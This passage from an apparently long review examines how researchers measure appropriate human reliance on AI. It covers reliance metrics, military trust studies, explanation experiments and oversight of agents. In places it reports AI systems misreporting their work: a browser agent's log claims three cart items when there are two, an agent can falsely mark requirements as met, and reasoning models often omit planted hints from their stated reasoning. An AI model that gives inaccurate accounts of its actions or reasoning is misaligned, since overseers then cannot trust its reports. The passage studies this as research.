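| Wrong, right, right | 21 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
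| Wrong, right, wrong | 9 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

In two other possible combinations, a person first agrees with the AI and then changes her answer, but the analyst never does this.

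On the traditional view, she accepts 71 of the 80 pieces of right advice, or 89%, and rejects 4 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, or 20%. On Schemmer and colleagues' measures, the same behaviour scores 70% and 40%. The traditional figures differ because they include the 50 cases where the AI confirmed her right answer, which count in her favour, and the ten where it confirmed her mistake, which count against her. The appropriateness view is therefore more useful to an employer who wants to know how the AI changes her decisions.

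But leaving out the cases of agreement is also a problem, because the measures then cannot detect any harm done by the AI's confirmation. The analyst might have looked at an image again if the AI had not agreed with her. To find out whether confirmation does such harm, researchers would have to give some people no advice and see how many corrected their own mistakes.

The labels are also confusing. On the dominance view, rightly switching to the AI's answer is "beneficial over-reliance", while other researchers use "over-reliance" only for mistakes. Anyone comparing two studies' results has to check which view each study uses.

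Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies used people without relevant expertise, and that seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. A method that makes people reject more advice, both correct and incorrect, could look successful in a study that measured only over-reliance.

### Relying too much, or at the wrong times

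The analyst falls 15 short of the 90 she could have got right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a method for calculating how much of such a shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much comes from following it in the wrong cases.

They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when the two disagree:

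$$\gamma = \Pr[\text{she follows the AI} \mid \text{she and the AI disagree}]$$

The analyst follows the AI in 27 of 40 disagreements, so her level is 67.5%. Guo and colleagues compare her with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. If the images contain enough clues to tell who is right in every case, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, a level of 75%, and get 90 answers right.

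Now suppose the ideal decision-maker had to follow the AI exactly 27 times, as the analyst did, but could choose when. It would choose 27 of the 30 cases where the AI was right and get 87 answers right. The analyst's shortfall therefore splits into two parts:

$$90 - 75 = (90 - 87) + (87 - 75) = 3 + 12$$

The analyst loses 3 right answers by following the AI at the wrong rate (reliance loss) and 12 by not telling its good advice from its bad (discrimination loss). Encouraging her to trust the AI a little more could gain her at most 3 right answers if her choices about when to follow it stayed as far from the ideal, while helping her recognise its mistakes could gain her 12.

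On this definition she under-relies on the AI, because 67.5% is below 75%. But she also accepts six of the ten wrong answers that she could have avoided, which many researchers would call over-reliance. Guo and colleagues think contradictions like this have misled people. When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, that suggests she should follow it more, but researchers often blame the bad advice she accepted.

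The result depends heavily on what the ideal decision-maker could have known. Suppose instead that nothing in the images indicates who is right when the analyst and the AI disagree. The best strategy would be to follow the AI every time, which would get 80 right. Following it in 27 randomly chosen disagreements would get 73.5 right on average, so her 75 would be slightly better than chance. Her main mistake would be following the AI too seldom. The same 100 decisions could therefore be a reason to train her to spot errors or to stop asking for her opinion.

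Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper and a lower limit for the ideal. For the upper limit, they treat every case as unique, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and let the decision-maker use only what the cases in a group have in common. Their main results use the upper limit, and they confirmed their conclusions with the lower limit.

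They reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

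Another experiment, by Lai and Tan, used hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two would barely have beaten the AI alone. An experiment like that can't show much about whether people and AI work well together.

In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who made their own prediction first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at telling when it was right. Asking for a first answer makes relative reliance measurable, but it can change how people rely on the AI, so the results may not apply to someone who sees the advice straight away.

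Guo and colleagues measure losses by outcomes, so some mistakes can count for more than others. For instance, missing a missile launcher could count 50 times as much as a false report. However, their framework assumes that a person must adopt either her own answer or the AI's, whereas a driver choosing a speed might settle on something in between. The framework also does not distinguish between discrimination loss that arises because a person misjudges the AI and loss that arises because she misjudges herself.

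### Measuring soldiers' trust in weapons

In 2023 the US Department of Defense founded the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to measure trust in the field. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute coordinated it. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI* (2023), the centre had about $20 million and was to develop standard methods for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy and whether people's trust matches them. Kim Sablon, the official responsible, hoped the 2025 budget would continue to fund it.

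Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the Army's part of the work, which covered armed drones and four-legged robots. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events:

- a tabletop wargame (13 soldiers)
- a demonstration in which drones dropped munitions (10)
- a virtual battlefield (26)
- mock combat between units over three weeks (18)
- an exercise that linked new sensors, weapons and vehicles (23)
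- live-fire trials (24)

The researchers thought existing questionnaires, including TOAST and the one by Jian and colleagues, were too general for weapons, so they wrote their own with help from experienced soldiers at West Point, the US military academy. The new questionnaire asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as staying concealed, providing covering fire and avoiding attacks on their own side.

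They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. If a questionnaire measures trust, its questions about trust should group together sensibly. The analysis produced four factors. The first concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, the second whether it was negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because positive questions about trust counted against it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suspected that a few questions were confusing or asked about two things at once.

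This result is not conclusive. The analysis used data from 67 soldiers across three events, which is a small sample for this technique. The soldiers also used different machines in different settings, so differences between the events might explain some of the odd pattern.

Low trust in the machines used in the live-fire trials would have been appropriate. Soldiers were supposed to use drones that performed with varying degrees of success, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it completed a round of practice.

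Besides using the questionnaire, Mezzacappa and colleagues spent a month with soldiers before, during and after the mock combat. They recorded them with body cameras and microphones as they planned missions, flew drones and assessed the damage. The recordings could show whether a soldier who says she trusts a drone keeps checking its video feed. The team also measured how much soldiers relied on the machines on the virtual battlefield. In 2025 it was still processing and analysing the data, and wrote that future funding for the centre would support a full interpretation. Two years after its launch, the centre had a large archive and a questionnaire that needed revision, but did not yet have a standard measure of calibrated trust for weapons.

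### Tracking trust during use

A questionnaire before and after an exercise can miss what happens in between. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that tries to track trust continuously and correct it. After each exchange, the software estimates from 0 to 1 how much the person trusts the chatbot, mostly from whether she accepted its answer and partly from her ratings. It also estimates how trustworthy the chatbot is, then subtracts one from the other:

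$$\text{gap} = \text{estimated human trust} - \text{estimated trustworthiness}$$

If the gap is above a small threshold, the software labels the person over-trusting and warns them to check the output. If the gap is below zero by more than the same amount, the software labels them under-trusting and tells them that the system generally performs well.

Fifteen people used the chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law, over 144 steps in total. Without their knowledge, a human observer planted flaws in some answers and recorded how serious each flaw was. These records determined the estimate of trustworthiness.

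In all 15 sessions, the software labelled the person as under-trusting before she had talked to the chatbot. Its initial estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness was 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. Its initial estimate of human trust came from a questionnaire, on which the average score was 0.658. Participants were fairly willing to trust the chatbot, rating their willingness at about 5 out of 7 on average, but a person would have had to average more than 6 out of 7 to count as well calibrated.

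Ding and colleagues call this a measurement mismatch. A benchmark score is the share of questions answered correctly, while a questionnaire score is a rating of how people feel, so putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable. Comparing them anyway could do harm, because the software responds to "under-trust" by encouraging people to rely on the chatbot more, when nobody has yet checked how good it is at the task.

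The estimate of human trust had problems too. It did not change after 16 of the 25 planted flaws or other drops in quality. People may have missed the flaws or noticed them but not thought they mattered, and the estimate cannot distinguish these cases. The scoring of the opening questionnaire also made people who worried more about privacy appear more trusting.

Timing also caused false alarms. The software lowered its estimate of trustworthiness when the observer planted a flaw, but could update its estimate of the person's trust only after she had read and rated the answer. It could therefore count her as over-trusting for a step because she hadn't seen the flaw yet. Driver-monitoring software that compared a car's condition with the driver's reactions would have to allow for the same delay.

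Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for legal tasks, where they considered the risks highest, yet the software flagged legal users least often. They now recommend starting from evidence about the task at hand, or withholding a verdict until there is enough. They also suggest tasks where people choose between options of known quality, so that a bad choice can clearly be attributed to the person. The experiment had 15 participants and a hidden observer, so it is better evidence about the software than about people.

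### From single answers to continuous supervision

Most of these measures suit a person who receives one piece of advice at a time. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mainly studied one-off choices with a known right answer, and have paid less attention to how reliance develops as people and systems change. The driver of a partly automated car, by contrast, doesn't decide how to steer before the car does, so she has no first answer to compare with the car's.

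It is also unclear what researchers should count. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 24,000 in a forty-minute drive. If the driver should take over once, for three seconds, but never does, she has still relied on the car appropriately for 99.9% of its decisions, even though she may have crashed. Researchers should therefore count situations where it matters whether the driver relies on the car or takes over, rather than individual decisions.

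Stepping in creates another difficulty, because it hides what would have happened otherwise. Researchers still know whether an AI's advice was right after an analyst rejects it, but when a driver grabs the wheel on a real road, nobody sees whether the car would have braked. In a simulator, researchers can find out by letting a copy of the car continue without her intervention.

Suppose a driver meets 200 simulated hazards, and copies of the simulation show that the car would have crashed in 20 of them without her. She takes over in time in 12 of those 20, and takes over needlessly in 9 of the other 180. The equivalents of Schemmer and colleagues' measures would be the share of crashes she prevents (60%) and the share of hazards the car could handle that she leaves to it (95%).

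She took over 21 times when 20 takeovers were needed, so her takeover count alone would make her look almost perfect. But if each takeover adds a loss of 1 and each crash a loss of 20, as in the earlier worked example, her total loss is $21 + 8 \times 20 = 181$. An ideal driver's loss would have been 20, and a driver who took over at every hazard would have had a loss of 200. Guo and colleagues' approach shows that nearly all her loss comes from taking over at the wrong moments, because 21 well-timed takeovers would have prevented every crash for a total loss of 21.

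Even these figures don't measure attention. If a driver looks at her phone for a minute and nothing goes wrong, she has relied heavily on the car, but a count of takeovers wouldn't show it. Researchers would also have to record where she looks and how long she takes to respond once trouble is visible.

Appropriate trust is also hard to measure when software agents take on long tasks, because users may not notice what the agents leave out. Williams points out that a lawyer can check a citation in an AI-drafted document, but nothing in the document will alert her to an important case it omitted. She could find the omission only by doing the research again. Researchers who measure only how often she catches visible errors will overestimate how well she supervises the agent. Planting omissions would help, but only where someone already knows what a complete answer contains.

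A simulator with a hazard every minute or two also keeps people alert, while a real system may go for months without a serious failure. A more realistic test would give each driver perhaps two uneventful hours and then a single failure. To observe 20 failures, researchers would need 40 hours of driving, and they would learn only whether each driver took over in time on that one occasion.

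## Do explanations make trust more appropriate?

An explanation can raise a person's trust in a system, so that she rates it more highly, and her reliance on it, so that she accepts more of its output. It can also help her tell right output from wrong. Only this last effect makes trust more appropriate, and researchers cannot detect it if they measure only ratings or acceptance.

Accuracy can also mislead. Suppose an operator reviews 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Her decision is correct if she accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. At first she accepts 70% of them regardless of quality, so she makes 56 + 6 = 62 correct decisions. When explanations are added, she finds them convincing and accepts 90% regardless of quality, which gives her 72 + 2 = 74. She makes more correct decisions but is no better at spotting mistakes. If only 30 of the 100 recommendations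 were right, the same rise in acceptance would reduce her correct decisions from 42 to 34.

### Persuasion and forced thinking

Many early successes may have been of this kind. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In nearly all of them, the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87%.

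Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks where people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 users judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the phrases that most influenced the AI.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw explanations of its answer reached 88%. That difference was not significant, and explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. With beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer mostly made people rely on it more, so they were more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

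Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the reviews, highlights chosen by a person instead of an algorithm brought no significant gain. The researchers also tried showing evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but doubting its answer did not tell them which answer was right, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

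Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, used cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that try to make people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these designs to medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

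The experiment used data from 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three meals out of four. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation at once | Forced thinking |
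|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think first reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that, on the meals it got right, people chose correctly roughly 72% of the time when they saw the explanation at once and 67% when they had to think first. Those who had to think first rejected more bad advice, but also more good advice. Still, the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice grew from about 8 percentage points to 19, so they probably got better at telling the two apart.

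The group without AI did best on the meals the AI got wrong. Every way of presenting the AI's help made people worse at noticing something that about half of them could have found alone.

People also rated the forced-thinking designs as more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes this as a trade-off, because the designs that most reduce over-reliance often frustrate their users. A company that chose its interface based on customer satisfaction could easily pick the one that lets more errors through.

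### When a check is worth the effort

People may accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefits, though only roughly and without noticing.

The idea can be written as a rule much like the earlier one for stepping in. Let $p$ be the chance that the output is wrong, $F$ the cost of acting on an error, $d$ the chance that a check catches the error, and $k$ the effort of checking. A check is worthwhile when

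$$p \times F \times d > k.$$

Suppose an output has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, an uncaught error does 50 units of harm, and a check has a 0.8 chance of catching the error. Checking then prevents 4 units of harm on average. A person will skip a check that takes 6 units of effort but make one that takes 3, so an explanation that cuts the effort from 6 to 3 leads her to check an output she would otherwise have accepted blindly.

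But an explanation can also change her estimate of $p$. If it sounds so competent that she puts the chance of error at 0.05, the gain appears to be only 2, and she skips even the easier check. This could be why explanations sometimes make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

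The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Following a line takes much less work than solving a maze that size by hand. When the researchers wrote the same path out in words ("left, up, right, up"), people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as they did with no explanation. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance, as the rule predicts.

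In the most extreme version, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people rarely follow advice they can see is wrong.

Explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze, though. The researchers gave every false path a visible flaw, and anyone can recognise a wall. A neural network that misclassifies a shadow as open road will not usually mark where it went wrong.

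The rule also implies that people have less reason to read explanations as systems improve, which becomes a problem when conditions change. If a system errs once in 1,000 cases instead of once in ten, the gain from a check in the example falls to 0.04, and hardly any explanation is quick enough to be worth reading. The driver who has stopped looking at her car's display after months of good driving has no reason to start again just before the low sun reaches its cameras, unless she learns that $p$ has risen.

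### The pooled results

Individual experiments can mislead because of their tasks or participants. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups.

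Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g = -0.23$). Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result. They suggested that researchers pay less attention to these features and more to how people and AI divide the work.

People's own ability mattered far more. When they were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone ($g = -0.54$). Both cases appeared in one experiment, where the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination scored 69%. In identifying birds in pictures, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect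 that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, teaching an operator the job may do more to make her trust appropriate than explaining the system to her.

The same three researchers later used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they covered 420 papers and again found that combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g = -0.35$).

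This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone ($p = 0.002$). This is some evidence in their favour, but the analysis was exploratory, and experiments that include explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The AI was also usually better than the people at decision tasks, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the AI would have improved their results, as it did for the operator with 80 right recommendations out of 100.

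In a 2026 review of studies on appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis found that 7 reported a positive effect from an intervention, 5 a negative effect and 6 no explicit effect. These counts don't measure the effect of explanations alone, because they include many other things. The negative group contains conditions such as difficult tasks and bad first impressions of the AI, while the positive group includes forced thinking, second opinions and one kind of explanation based on deduction. The most common kinds of explanation, which give examples or highlight features, are in the no-effect group, as are displays of uncertainty.

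Nearly all of these studies used novices, so they are weak evidence about trained drone operators or radiologists. Most also examined advice on single questions. There is less work on learned policies, but one result is more hopeful. People who saw critical states took control more often from the worse of two driving policies.

### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users may see it or a summary of it.

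Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations affect people who cannot easily check the answer. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates to judge how DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment.

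| What people saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

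Palod and colleagues found that people who read the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, without accepting more wrong ones. According to the last column of their results, these readers were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw arguments on both sides. These results are more favorable to the model's reasoning than their conclusion that it persuades people without informing them.

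Arguments for and against produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which makes them attractive when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a correct one. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance. A larger experiment would be worthwhile, because asking a model to argue against its own answer takes almost no extra effort.

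Participants' own opinions of the explanations were unreliable. In 83% of responses, the highest rate, they said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The full reasoning had the lowest rate, 56.5%. But a different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards, so it could not have shown them how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer.

Even a model's full reasoning may not show what produced its answer. Researchers can test this by planting a hint in a question and, when the model follows it, checking whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that models often leave such hints out. Palod and colleagues also cite experiments in which sound reasoning and correct answers were only loosely related. These experiments mostly used models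 from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better or worse. Leading developers usually show users a summary of the reasoning, which can omit the real cause even when the full reasoning includes it.

How closely an explanation needs to match the model's actual reasoning depends on what the reader wants to know. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes explanations that help people predict what a model will do from explanations that help them judge whether a given answer is correct. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how the model found its answer, because the proof can be valid even if the model got there some other way. But an operator who wants to predict whether an agent will behave the same way tomorrow needs the real reason for its behavior, because without it she has no basis for her prediction.

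Explanations seem safer when people can check them against sources. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, users had the evidence documents at hand. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and users often went to the evidence to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could check reduced over-reliance on the wrong ones. Both results fit the view that over-reliance depends on how much effort checking takes, since a document one click away makes checking easy.

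### Supervising agents

An agent that carries out a long task gives people more to check than a single answer does. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that uses a web browser and logs each step. In their first study, people used the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

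In a later study, people who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. People found the fewest errors when they were shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, the format that emphasised the process most. A plan can look sensible even when the agent misread a web page halfway through.

The researchers then built a clearer display. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged four results with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong.

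People judged 37 of 48 results correctly with the new display, compared with 35 before. The published averages imply that this gain came from accepting more right results, since people missed 11 of the 24 wrong ones with either display. But their average confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8, on a scale of 1 to 7, with the new display. Its marks followed the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent falsely reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick.

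When people did find an error with the new display, they took about 40 seconds less, which helps anyone with many results to review. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which few people would do at home. This may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

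### A car that gives the wrong reason

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) examined the opposite case, where the system acts correctly but its explanations are poor. In the study, 232 people watched short driving-simulator videos, such as one of a car slowing for a pedestrian in fog. The car always drove lawfully, and the three versions of each scene differed only in the explanation.

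In the accurate version, the car might announce that it was braking because a pedestrian was crossing the road. In the second, it named the right action but gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. In the third, it also got the action wrong, announcing that it was merging right when it was braking.

| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
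| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car and not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that bad explanations lowered people's opinion of the driving, since the driving was the same. Whether the loss of trust was a mistake depends on where the explanation comes from, which a passenger has no way to know. If the explanation and the steering use the same perception software, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist has a fault that could affect its driving at the next crossing, and the passenger is right to worry. If a separate program generates the explanation, the error is weaker evidence about the driving.

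Confidence fell further when the announced action would have caused a crash if the car had carried it out. That is a sensible response to the first possibility, since dangerous misunderstandings are the ones a passenger needs to worry about.

Participants in the experiment watched videos and reported what they would do, but they could not take control of the car. Most were young, and each saw both the accurate and faulty versions of the same scenes, which made the faults easier to notice than they would be on a real trip. The experiment also did not test the more dangerous case of a car that drives badly while giving a calm and plausible reason.

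People may not want the explanation that helps them most. Kaufman and colleagues describe a driving study by Koo and colleagues in which drivers were safer when the car explained both how it was acting and why, but preferred to hear only why.

### What else could an operator have instead?

The obvious alternative to an explanation is a confidence score, which takes a second to read. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did as well as people who also saw explanations. But confidence scores have to be accurate to be useful. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their classifier's scores before showing them, and people working with Conlon and colleagues' simulated robot followed its confidence reports even when the reports were random.

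People also cannot tell from confidence scores which of several equally confident answers are wrong. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. To identify the wrong answers, a person needs knowledge that the system lacks or an explanation that exposes the fault.

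Practice with feedback might help people learn when to rely on an AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues let everyone practise with the AI and learn which answers were right, because people in pilot studies had behaved erratically until they were used to it. Bansal and colleagues told people after every question whether they had been right. On the book reviews, where most people could spot most of the AI's mistakes unaided, explanations made people more accurate, not less, when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that people had seen the AI make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less.

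These experiments cannot show how practice compares with explanation, because everyone in them received feedback. Practice also has limits. In a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, students saw an aid make mistakes and then distrusted even a reliable one. If failures are rare, an operator may practise for weeks without seeing any, so a trainer would have to plant them in a simulator and then tell the operator how rare they really are.

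With independent testing, the operator does not have to catch the error herself as it happens. Tests can measure how often the system fails in each condition, which is the $p$ she needs to decide whether a check is worthwhile. They can also make hidden faults visible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty programs. People readily identified the fault when it made an automated check fail, but when the faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Many had examined the code, but with general checks that could not have revealed the problem.

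A passed test can create overtrust. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers who use software agents treat test results as guarantees that the code is correct, partly because reviewing the code is so difficult. These developers would be safer if someone other than the agent wrote the tests and stated what they did not cover.

For the driver in low sun, test results and a timely warning would be more useful than an explanation, which would come too late. But an analyst with ten minutes to study a satellite image has time to read an explanation and compare it with the image. If the system reports a missile launcher and the explanation highlights a shadow, that could give her reason to doubt the report.

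### Explanations for other people

Defenders of explanation can reply that these experiments test only one of its uses. Bansal and colleagues list others, including helping developers debug a model, teaching people to do a task and meeting legal requirements. Developers and crash investigators have time to test an explanation, and someone refused a loan may need one to contest the decision, even if it would not have helped the bank decide better.

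The reply is right that explanations could still have value if they failed to help hurried users, but that defence does not cover false explanations. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations misled data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. An engineer who believes a wrong account of a crash will repair the wrong part. If a bank tells an applicant that its system rejected her for low income when the real reason was something else, she gains nothing by raising her income.
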